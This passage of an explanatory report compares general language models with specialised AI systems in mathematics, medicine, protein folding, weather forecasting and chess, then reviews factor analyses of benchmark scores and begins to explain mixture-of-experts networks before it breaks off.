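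Contest problems also have an unusual advantage for training, because a computer can often check the answer. Ficek and colleagues trained their small model by having it attempt each problem 16 times and running the programs it wrote. A program that passed every test earned a reward of 1, and any other earned 0. Their method compares attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing from a problem if all 16 succeed or all 16 fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of getting both results is

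1 − *p*¹⁶ − (1 − *p*)¹⁶

This is about 81% when the model solves the problem one time in ten, but only 15% when it does so one time in a hundred. A developer therefore needs many problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, and a reliable way to check answers. Programming contests supply both, but much other work doesn't. Nobody can run a program to find out whether a legal brief will persuade a judge, so a developer has to rely on ratings from people or another model, which may be wrong.

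Even in mathematics, checking becomes difficult once the problems have no prepared solutions. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the organisers of a recent test of research-level mathematics paid experts to spend two days reviewing the AI's proofs. The 2025 olympiad results are an intermediate case. General models learned to write proofs in ordinary language, which can't be checked as mechanically as programs, so this kind of training may work in fields without perfect automatic checks. But olympiad problems still have known solutions and clear marking rules.

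### Whether formal proof tools are still useful

General models won gold in 2025 without Lean, but developers still use it. In December 2025, Axiom Math tried its system AxiomProver on the Putnam, a difficult contest for university students in North America. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the system proved all 12 problems in Lean, eight of them within the exam time. AxiomProver also translates problems into Lean by itself, which people had to do for AlphaProof. Axiom told reporters that five journals had accepted its system's proofs, in articles otherwise written by people (Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026)).

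The main advantage of a formal proof is that readers don't have to trust the model that wrote it. A proof in ordinary language may hide a false step that takes a specialist weeks to find, whereas the proof checker Lean checks every step of a formal proof automatically. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because a translation that replaces "every" with "some" could lead to a valid proof of something trivial.

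A general model can also write a proof in Lean, read the error messages and correct its mistakes, much as it runs a program to check its arithmetic. Luong and Lockhart expect agents that combine ordinary language with formal checking to become valuable to mathematicians. Such an agent would pair a broad model with an extremely narrow checker, so its success would support both general models and specialised tools.

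### Language models for finance and medicine

Developers have also trained language models for particular professions. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. It beat the open general models of the time on financial tasks. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues compared it with GPT-4, OpenAI's general model. On questions about financial reports that required several steps of calculation, GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%, but BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and companies.

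Medicine followed a similar course. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model adapted to medicine, scored 86.5% in 2023 on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Within months, researchers at Microsoft got 90.2% from GPT-4 without further training. They included similar questions with worked answers in their prompts and chose the most common answer from several of the model's responses. This shows that a general model can do better than an adapted one, but the prompting was a form of specialisation.

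More recent comparisons separate the effect of specialised training from that of size. In 2025 Google adapted its 27-billion-parameter general model, Gemma 3, to medicine, which raised its MedQA score from about 75% to 88%. The much larger general model DeepSeek R1 still scored higher, but by no more than three points and at roughly ten times the running cost. In December 2025 Vishwanath and colleagues found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all outperformed two AI tools sold to doctors on a set of medical questions. But exam questions leave out much of a doctor's work, such as examining a patient and noticing what the patient hasn't mentioned.

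Doctors and hospitals may also choose a specialised model for reasons other than accuracy. In January 2026 Google released MedGemma 1.5, a medical model with four billion parameters. It scored 69% on MedQA, compared with 64% for its predecessor and over 90% for the best general models. But it is small enough to run offline, so a hospital can adapt it and keep patients' records on its own computers. Google also trained it to interpret three-dimensional CT and MRI scans, and the text that general models learn from is much less help with that task.

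## Proteins, weather and chess: specialised systems against general models

General models have overtaken systems built for contest mathematics, but in late 2026 they were still far behind systems built to predict protein structures or play chess. Weather forecasting also relies on specialised systems, although the broadest can now forecast air pollution and ocean waves too.

### Protein structures

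A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the position of each atom in the folded protein from the amino acid sequence. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

AlphaFold 2's design draws on the evolution and geometry of proteins. The system first searches databases for related proteins from other species. As *Starting at Go* explains, amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, even if they are far apart along the chain. For example, a positive charge on one may attract a negative charge on the other. If a mutation reverses one charge, the two will repel each other, but a second mutation that reverses the other charge will restore the attraction. Two positions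 that repeatedly change together are therefore likely to touch.

AlphaFold 2 also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and updates the entries in groups of three to keep the distances consistent. If amino acid A is 5 units from B and B is 5 units from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 units apart. A final stage places the amino acids in space. The system then feeds its results back in as inputs and repeats the process three times, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

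Every two years, teams compete in CASP to predict protein structures that laboratories have found but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a summed score of 244.0, and the next team had 92.1. John Jumper and colleagues reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that AlphaFold's accuracy was competitive with experiment in most cases. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, an overview of the 2024 contest, describes the problem as largely solved for single proteins since then.

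AlphaFold 3 (2024) also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found it slightly better than methods based on AlphaFold 2 at predicting how several proteins fit together, but the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 made very many attempts. AlphaFold 3 was not noticeably worse at proteins despite its broader scope, but its design also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of breadth.

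Other successors remove parts of the original design. ESMFold replaces the search for related proteins with a language model trained on protein sequences, and SimpleFold also does without the table of pairs. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, compared such systems by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 (a perfect match). A score above about 0.5 usually means that the overall shape is right. On 334 proteins, ESMFold scored 0.869 and the largest SimpleFold 0.842. OpenDDE, a more recent program, scored 0.938 with related sequences and 0.438 without them. That drop exaggerates the importance of related sequences, because OpenDDE relies on them and ESMFold does well without them. But the best result still came from a system that used this knowledge about proteins, despite Sutton's bitter lesson.

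Liu and colleagues also asked four general models to write out the coordinates of 180 proteins, each with at most 300 amino acids, without tools. They compared the results with those of a random walk, which places each amino acid at a realistic distance from the last but in a random direction.

| System | FoldBench proteins | CASP16 proteins | Structures from early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
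| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.158 | 0.178 | 0.147 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.197 | 0.187 | 0.162 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.213 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 | 0.224 | 0.198 |
| ESMFold | 0.841 | 0.750 | 0.902 |

The general models almost always produced coordinates in a readable format, so formatting errors don't explain their low scores. They had been trained on a great deal of text about proteins, but this did not enable them to calculate a structure.

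### Teaching a language model to fold proteins

Developers can give a general model this ability with further training. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) started with Qwen3-8B, a general language model, left its original parameters unchanged and trained about 700 million new ones. The resulting model scored 0.840 on the same 334 proteins, slightly more than a SimpleFold model with 700 million parameters (0.832). A version they trained only to fold proteins scored 0.846, so learning to answer questions as well lowered the score by only 0.006.

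RumiFold shows that one model can discuss proteins in ordinary language and predict their structures about as well as some dedicated systems. But it still depends on a specialised network for a description of each amino acid, and SimpleFold was better at local detail. RumiFold therefore doesn't refute Goldfeder and colleagues, who used AlphaFold to argue that a general system could match a specialist only by developing specialised parts of its own.

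Learning to fold also helped RumiFold predict what proteins do. It scored 0.683 on a test of protein function, compared with 0.638 for a similar model without the folding training. It is less clear whether such training helps with unrelated tasks. In *Calpha*, Liu and colleagues retrained all the parameters of another general model, Qwen3.5-9B, mostly on protein tasks. Its accuracy on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, a clear case of negative transfer.

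Largely the same team got the opposite result from the same base model with much lighter training. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained only 43 million added parameters in the language model, using questions about the structures of 1,000 proteins. The model's average score on ten tests of spatial, scientific and other reasoning rose from 45.1% to 48.3%. Training on the same questions with mismatched answers did not help, so the gain doesn't come from practice with the format alone. The two experiments used different tests, so they are hard to compare directly, but they suggest that transfer depends on how developers teach a new skill as well as on the skill itself.

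### Weather forecasting

A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between the cells. GraphCast, which Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2023, learned instead from 39 years of past weather. It receives the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now. During training, its developers compared each prediction with the weather that followed and adjusted the network to reduce the squared error. For a ten-day forecast, GraphCast makes 40 predictions in sequence, using each as part of the input for the next.

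GraphCast was more accurate than the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90% of 1,380 measures. It produced a forecast in less than a minute on a single specialised processor, whereas the physics-based forecast needs a supercomputer.

Training on squared error can favour forecasts of weather that can't happen. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 20 metres per second to either town A or town B, with equal chances, and leave the other town calm. A forecast that picks one town is perfect half the time and wrong by 20 at both towns the other half, so its squared error averages (0 + 800) / 2 = 400. A forecast of 10 for both towns always has a squared error of 100 + 100 = 200. Training favours this second forecast, although neither town can have winds of 10. GenCast (2024), a later Google DeepMind system, avoids the problem by generating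 many separate forecasts, so some have the storm at A and others at B. It did better than the European Centre's own set of forecasts on 97% of 1,320 measures.

Even with learned models, weather forecasting still needs physics-based ones. GraphCast learned from a historical record that combines observations with a physics-based model, and it starts each forecast from an estimate of current weather made the same way. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) found that the European Centre's physics-based model was still better at predicting record heat, cold and wind, which by definition go beyond a learned model's training data. Since February 2025, the Centre has run its own learned model alongside the physics-based one.

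Aurora, which Cristian Bodnar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a broader system. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data, then adapted copies to separate tasks. These copies matched or beat the standard physics-based forecasts on 74% of measures for air pollution and 86% for ocean waves. The team also reported that Aurora did at least as well as GraphCast on 94% of measures for ordinary weather.

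Aurora has about 35 times as many parameters as GraphCast, so breadth alone can't explain its performance. But its developers found that more varied training data improved its forecasts, which is evidence of positive transfer. Breadth also helps with tasks that have little data, such as forecasting air pollution, for which reliable global records cover far fewer years than those for temperature and wind. However, Aurora is a generalist only within Earth science and can't, for example, translate text or write a program.

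### Chess

Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* explains that chess engines such as Stockfish examine millions of positions a second, while language models consider far fewer and rely more on recognising patterns. The website chessbenchllm has language models play against one another and against programs with known ratings. The models receive the position and the moves so far, and can't use an engine. The table gives some November 2026 results from the site's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*.

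| Player | Rating (95% interval) | Games | Legal on first attempt | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eubos, a chess engine | 2,357 (fixed) | 64 | 100% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 2,243 (2,038–2,449) | 13 | 99.8% | $0.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 1,996 (1,895–2,096) | 61 | 99.5% | At least $1.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 1,783 (1,410–2,156) | 4 | 98.7% | About $0.98 |
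| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (2023) | 1,643 (1,545–1,741) | 118 | 99.6% | $0.04 |
| Random legal moves | 400 (fixed) | 2,003 | 100% | – |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 378 (258–498) | 38 | 97.2% | At least $1.06 |

The best general models now play chess well by amateur standards. Less than a year earlier, *LLM CHESS* (2025) had found that only one of the models it rated, o3, was better than the average player on chess.com. But skill at chess doesn't closely follow general ability. GPT-5.5 played about as well as a program that picks moves at random, and much worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a far older and generally weaker model.

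The best models rarely attempt illegal moves, but the risk adds up over a game. If 99.5% of a model's first attempts are legal and it makes 40 moves, the chance that every first attempt is legal is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%. The model will therefore attempt an illegal move in roughly one game in five or six. Chessbenchllm allows one retry before the player forfeits. A chess engine's program, by contrast, generates only legal moves.

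Eubos is much weaker than Stockfish, whose rating has passed 3,700, according to Chessdom. That figure comes from games between engines, so subtracting 2,243 from it would not give a meaningful gap. Ratings for the same model also vary with the scale. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1,415 on one scale, but it rates above 2,000 on chessbenchllm.

A comparison with Magnus Carlsen, who is rated about 2,840, avoids part of this problem. Chessbenchllm estimates that Gemini 4 Carbon would have an official human rating of about 2,130. The 710-point gap gives the model an expected score of less than 2% against Carlsen, who himself has no realistic chance against Stockfish.

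General language models are limited at chess mainly by their training, not by their network design. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a Llama language model that was trained on chess and reached an estimated rating of 2,630, about the level of a strong grandmaster. Developers of general models have little reason to spend much of their training on chess.

### AlphaZero: a general method and a narrow player

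AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, learned chess without studying any human games. Its network receives a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search uses these estimates to choose each move. AlphaZero plays against itself, and the network learns to predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games. As its predictions improve, the search chooses better moves, which the network then learns from.

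In a 1,000-game match against the Stockfish of the time, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so its learned judgement made up for much less searching. Stockfish's developers have since added a small neural network that is fast enough to run on millions of positions a second.

The same learning method also mastered Go and shogi, a Japanese game related to chess. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* therefore calls AlphaZero a general game-playing system. But DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so although the method could learn several games, each network could play only one. The method also needed a perfect simulator of the game and a clear winner, which business negotiations, for example, lack.

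### Conditions that favour specialists

Proteins and weather involve large amounts of data that people don't record as text. GraphCast's grid has about a million points, with 227 values at each, so a ten-day forecast in 40 steps contains more than nine billion numbers. A language model that wrote 100 of them every second would take about three years. A network designed for grids can produce all the values for a step at once.

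All three fields also have a precise measure of success. Developers can compare a prediction with a measured structure or the observed weather, and every chess game has a result. This alone doesn't favour specialists, because contest mathematics has clear answers too, and general models won there. Mathematical proofs are much closer than atomic coordinates to the text that general models learn from.

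The number of uses matters as well. If a specialist costs *F* to develop and *c* per use, and an equally good general model costs *g* per use, the specialist is cheaper after

*n* = *F* / (*g* − *c*)

uses. For example, a specialist that cost $1 million to develop and a tenth of a cent to run would become cheaper than a general model at 35 cents per use after about 2.9 million uses. A chess website can easily reach that number, but a law firm with an unusual type of contract can't. The calculation changes if the general model is too slow to be useful at any price. A forecast of tomorrow's storm is worthless the day after tomorrow, and a chess engine that must examine millions of positions can't wait several seconds for an opinion on each.

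### General models that use specialised tools

A general model doesn't have to predict a protein's structure itself if it can run AlphaFold. Customers can already buy general models connected to specialised tools. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences with human-level performance at some tasks* (Buntz, 2025) describes a version of Claude connected to laboratory records, a database of scientific papers and software for analysing single cells. The customer uses one broad system, but other programs supply much of its competence in biology.

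How much the general model contributes depends on the task. If it always plays the move Stockfish recommends, it adds nothing to the chess. In biology, someone has to decide which of many proteins to study, notice when a prediction conflicts with an earlier experiment, and choose what to test next. A general model may help with these decisions even if it can't predict a protein's structure.

A specialised program can also control how a general model's output is used. In AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve, for example, a language model generates ideas and a narrow procedure selects which to keep. Drexler's services could be organised with either the general model or the specialised program in control, although such a procedure is harder to specify in advance for open-ended work.

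When a language model calls a folding program, its general knowledge can influence the prediction only through the inputs the program accepts, as Liu and colleagues point out in *Calpha*. A biologist may have evidence that a protein changes shape when it binds to a drug, but the program may have no way to use it. Liu and colleagues want a single model whose reasoning can affect the structure it predicts, but they haven't yet tested whether this works. In their experiments so far, passing information about a protein through the language model has not made the predictions more accurate than passing it directly to the folding program.

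### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic credited Claude with finding a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that they narrowed these down to 3,500 and then to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA beside one of the genes, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. People gave the agents initial instructions and carried out the laboratory experiments.

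Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years. He said they had not published their findings but had shared important ones with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre said Anthropic might have used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

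Mestre may have found the system first. That would affect who deserves scientific credit, but if Claude found it independently, the discovery would still be evidence of what a general model can do. Evidence that Claude had learned about the system from Mestre's work would undermine that conclusion. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that this happened, and adds that Anthropic acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme. Anthropic instead credits Claude with discovering the repeating DNA beside it.

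Anthropic did not publish the exact instructions, so it is also unclear how much the agents decided for themselves. The announced results had not been peer reviewed, and nobody had established what the system does or shown that it can edit genes. For now, the case is better evidence that general models can find promising leads in large scientific databases than that they can replace the specialised tools and experiments biologists use to investigate those leads.

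## Test scores of AI models: one ability or several

GPT-5.5 was among the strongest general models in mid-2026, yet it played chess about as well as a program that picks moves at random. To find out how closely skill at one task is usually related to skill at others, researchers put many models' benchmark scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and calculate how strongly each pair of columns correlates. If the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the rest, one number per model is enough to reproduce most of the table, but it takes more if some models excel at mathematics and others at reading.

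Psychologists use factor analysis and principal component analysis to study the general factor in people. The same methods can be applied to AI test scores, with each model taking the place of a person. Principal component analysis usually attributes a somewhat higher percentage of the variance to the general factor than factor analysis does for the same data, because it also counts some of the variance specific to single tests.

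### How many dimensions the scores have

Most studies find one dimension that accounts for well over half of the differences between models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. The first principal component was a weighted average of all eight scores and explained nearly 80% of the variance. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together the three explained about 97%.

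Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests. All correlations between the tests were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor explained 66% of the variance. They suggest that the pattern is stronger in models partly because the scores contain less random error, since many of the tests had hundreds of questions and a model doesn't get tired. The tests were also less varied than a good set of human tests; for example, none measured spatial ability.

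Two analyses found that one dimension dominates AI models' test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor behind the scores of 156 models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even stronger component in a small set of 19 models.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) concluded instead, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, that these capabilities are "not monolithic". They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). But the average correlation between their tasks was 0.56. By the formula used for animal tests, a single component would explain at least (1 + 26 × 0.56) / 27 of the variance, or 58%. Their data therefore also contain a strong general dimension,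 which their method divided among three partly correlated factors.

Among the 29 models, those that developers had trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). Such a trade-off is plausible because instruction training moves a model away from simply imitating text. However, the models also differed in size and developer, so the comparison can't show that instruction training caused both differences.

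In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research organisation Epoch AI analysed newer benchmarks, including long tasks for agents. The first component explains about half of the variance in scores. A second, barely distinguishable from noise, separates models good at agent tasks from those good at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all from Anthropic's Claude family. The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Not every model had been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of similar models.

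| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by one component |
| Epoch AI | – | Up to 39 | About 50% by one component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
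| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |

As with people and animals, the percentages depend on the choice of tests, so they are only roughly comparable.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the common dimension to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index places models and benchmarks on the same scale, and Epoch AI fits a curve to each benchmark that relates a model's capability *C* to its expected score. A simple curve of this kind is

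expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* determines how quickly scores rise. If *D* is 150 and *a* is 0.1, a model at 140 should get 27% of the answers right, a model at 150 should get 50%, and a model at 160 should get 73%. A computer looks for the capabilities and curves that best fit all the observed scores. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that took both tests, which helps when old benchmarks become too easy for new models.

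Epoch AI scores models on a scale with no maximum, on which it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. ProPakistani (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. In September, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167.

The forum post *General capability* compares these numbers to IQ scores, because modelling assumptions determine the size of each interval. A rise from 130 to 140 is not necessarily the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. AlphaFold can't take most of the tests, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its field.

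The index is built on the assumption that one dimension is enough to describe the test scores, so a high value doesn't show that a general ability exists. A close match between the fitted scores and the actual scores is better evidence, and Epoch AI reports a very good match.

### Why scores might rise together

As with the general factor in people, a strong common dimension doesn't have to come from one mechanism. Suppose ten tests measure ten unrelated skills, but larger models are better at all of them. Differences in scale contribute a variance of 9 to each test, and everything specific to the test contributes 1. Any two tests then correlate at 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9, and the first component explains 91% of the variance. Among models of similar scale, the skills are just as separate, but the shared variance might be only 1. The correlation is then 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5, and the first component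 explains 55% of the variance.

Real scores show a smaller drop of the same kind. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed 4,395 models on 19 sets of problems, including logic puzzles and sarcasm. The average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he adjusted for the number of parameters. He argues that the general factors in earlier studies mostly reflect model size.

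The figures don't fully support that. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated with the number of parameters at only 0.54, so parameter count explains about 29% of the variance in it. But parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, because training a small model on more text can make up for its size. Ruan and colleagues used training computation, which reflects both model size and the amount of training text. Within each family of models, their first component followed it closely. Some of the correlation that remained after Kearns's adjustment may therefore be due to scale.

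Newer models also tend to be better at everything. Krakauer allowed for this by comparing each model's scores with those expected for its release date, which reduced the first component from 90% to 77%. Models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size, so this adjustment is incomplete too.

Krakauer thinks the common dimension is weakening as developers build models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The second figure comes from four models, so the first component had to explain at least a third of the variance whatever their scores. The lower figure may also reflect benchmarks that had become too easy, since models that all score above 90% differ too little to show much correlation. When Krakauer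 analysed the older and newer models together, the first component still explained more than 90% of the variance.

He also reports that most of the correlations between five benchmarks turn negative once he removes the general component, and takes this as a sign of underlying specialisation. The average correlation was −0.24. But the general component weights the five tests almost equally, so after its removal each model's remainders add up to roughly zero, and the correlations would average about −1/4 even without any specialisation. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming tasks (0.53), which suggests that there are some narrower abilities besides the general one.

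Scores can also rise together because customers want many unrelated skills and developers pay to improve them all at once. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation. On the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises scores on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI sees the pattern in Claude's scores as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

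Overlap between benchmarks also strengthens the common dimension. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a test on European history and a test on American history correlated at 0.97, and three collections of factual questions correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Adding tests this similar provides hardly any new information about how broad a model's ability is.

### Uneven profiles

Test scores can be highly correlated across models even when each model is much better at some tests than others. If three models score 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 in vision, the correlation is 1, although every model is much worse at vision. To see this unevenness, researchers have to compare a single model's scores on different tests.

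Hendrycks and colleagues provide scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities. They based these abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human test scores. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow skills at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch.

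Hendrycks and colleagues divide the points for each ability among narrower skills. General knowledge, for example, has two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as deciding whether "tref" rhymes with "gref". Graders use the best tests available, rather than a fixed exam, to decide whether a system can do each kind of task, so they may disagree.

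| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

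GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 on memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Hendrycks and colleagues list only these two models on the project's website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses their published scores. The table therefore shows how unevenly models improved up to 2025, and some of the gaps may have closed since then.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can use a model's strengths to hide its weaknesses, and they call such workarounds "capability contortions". A model that can't retain what it learned yesterday can reread a long record of earlier work each time, and a model that misremembers facts can search for them. A customer may not care how a model remembers a project as long as it does, but rereading becomes more expensive as the record grows, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it fails on tasks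 that require days or weeks of accumulated experience.

The total score can also hide weaknesses. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system with no lasting memory loses only a tenth of the marks. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a system could score 90% and still be severely limited by "amnesia", so they recommend reporting all ten scores.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) looks for an alternative to the simple average, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses. One option is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5 would score zero on this measure because it scores zero for memory storage. If it earned one point there, its geometric mean would jump to about 49%, while its ordinary total would rise from 57% to 58%. Neither figure is a good substitute for the ten separate scores, because a single gap can determine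 the geometric mean but has little effect on the total.

### Human categories applied to machines

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes which abilities vary together in people, and the same groupings may not hold for machines. To test this, Ilić and Gignac sorted their 12 tests into four of the theory's categories (reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) and tried to fit a statistical model with a factor for each. It produced impossible values. A model with a general factor and one smaller factor, which combined knowledge with reading and writing, did fit. The human categories may still be a useful list of things to test, but an AI model's score in one category is weaker evidence of its untested skills than the same score would be for a person.

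*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and claims that a general factor in language models has nothing in common with the human one. It attributes the factor in models to their training data, network design and the way they process text. These causes are plausible, but the paper states its claim as a theorem when only experiments could establish them. It also objects that eight models all got perfect scores on a 50-question knowledge test. This mainly shows that the test was too easy to tell them apart, which can also happen with people.

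Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to any single scale of intelligence applies more to the total than to the ten separate scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that one advantage of borrowing the categories from psychology is that researchers fixed them in advance, so a developer can't claim AGI by choosing only the areas where its model excels. The paper also notes that covering ten areas doesn't test whether a system can cope with new conditions. The score therefore measures breadth of competence better than breadth of learning, except in the memory storage section and some of the reasoning tasks.

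### Predicting one ability from another

Scores on simple tests can predict performance on some harder tasks. Ruan and colleagues fitted their formula to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. Programming ability contributed most to the prediction. GPT-4's results already existed, so this was a test on data they had held back rather than a forecast.

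Test scores predict each other less reliably across different kinds of task. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. Squaring these figures shows that a model's rank on one benchmark typically accounts for about 62% of the variation in rank on another in the same category, and 46% in a different category. Epoch AI cautions that comparisons over long periods produce higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. The figures may therefore be too optimistic for someone choosing between two new models.

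Factor studies are least informative about abilities that all models lack. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores can't correlate with anything because they don't vary, so the missing ability doesn't appear as a separate dimension. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, and general models were nearly as bad at writing out protein structures. A general factor that explains 90% of the variance in benchmark scores is no reason to expect the next model to be able to do either.

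The future of general models depends heavily on whether the common dimension is deep or contingent. If it is deep, better models should also improve at jobs that nobody trained them for, and the need for specialised systems should shrink even in small fields. If it is contingent, a developer can still put many skills into one model, but has to pay for each. General models would then keep getting broader where enough customers cover the cost, and specialised systems would last longer elsewhere. Epoch AI suggests checking this with a benchmark that measures something unusual, to see whether the scores still follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual.

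## Inside large networks: whether specialised parts form

To investigate whether a general model uses the same parts for translation and arithmetic, researchers can record which parts are active on each task, or remove a part and see what the model can no longer do. Test scores can't show this because they measure only the model's answers. In a mixture of experts, developers build in separate parts from the start.

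### How a mixture of experts works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and changes these numbers layer by layer. In a mixture of experts, many of the layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them:

1. A small network called the router gives every expert a score for the token. It multiplies matching numbers in two lists and adds the results, much as Drexler proposed for matching requests to services.
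2. The layer keeps the few experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
3. It turns their scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses these to add up the experts' outputs.

The layer's output is therefore

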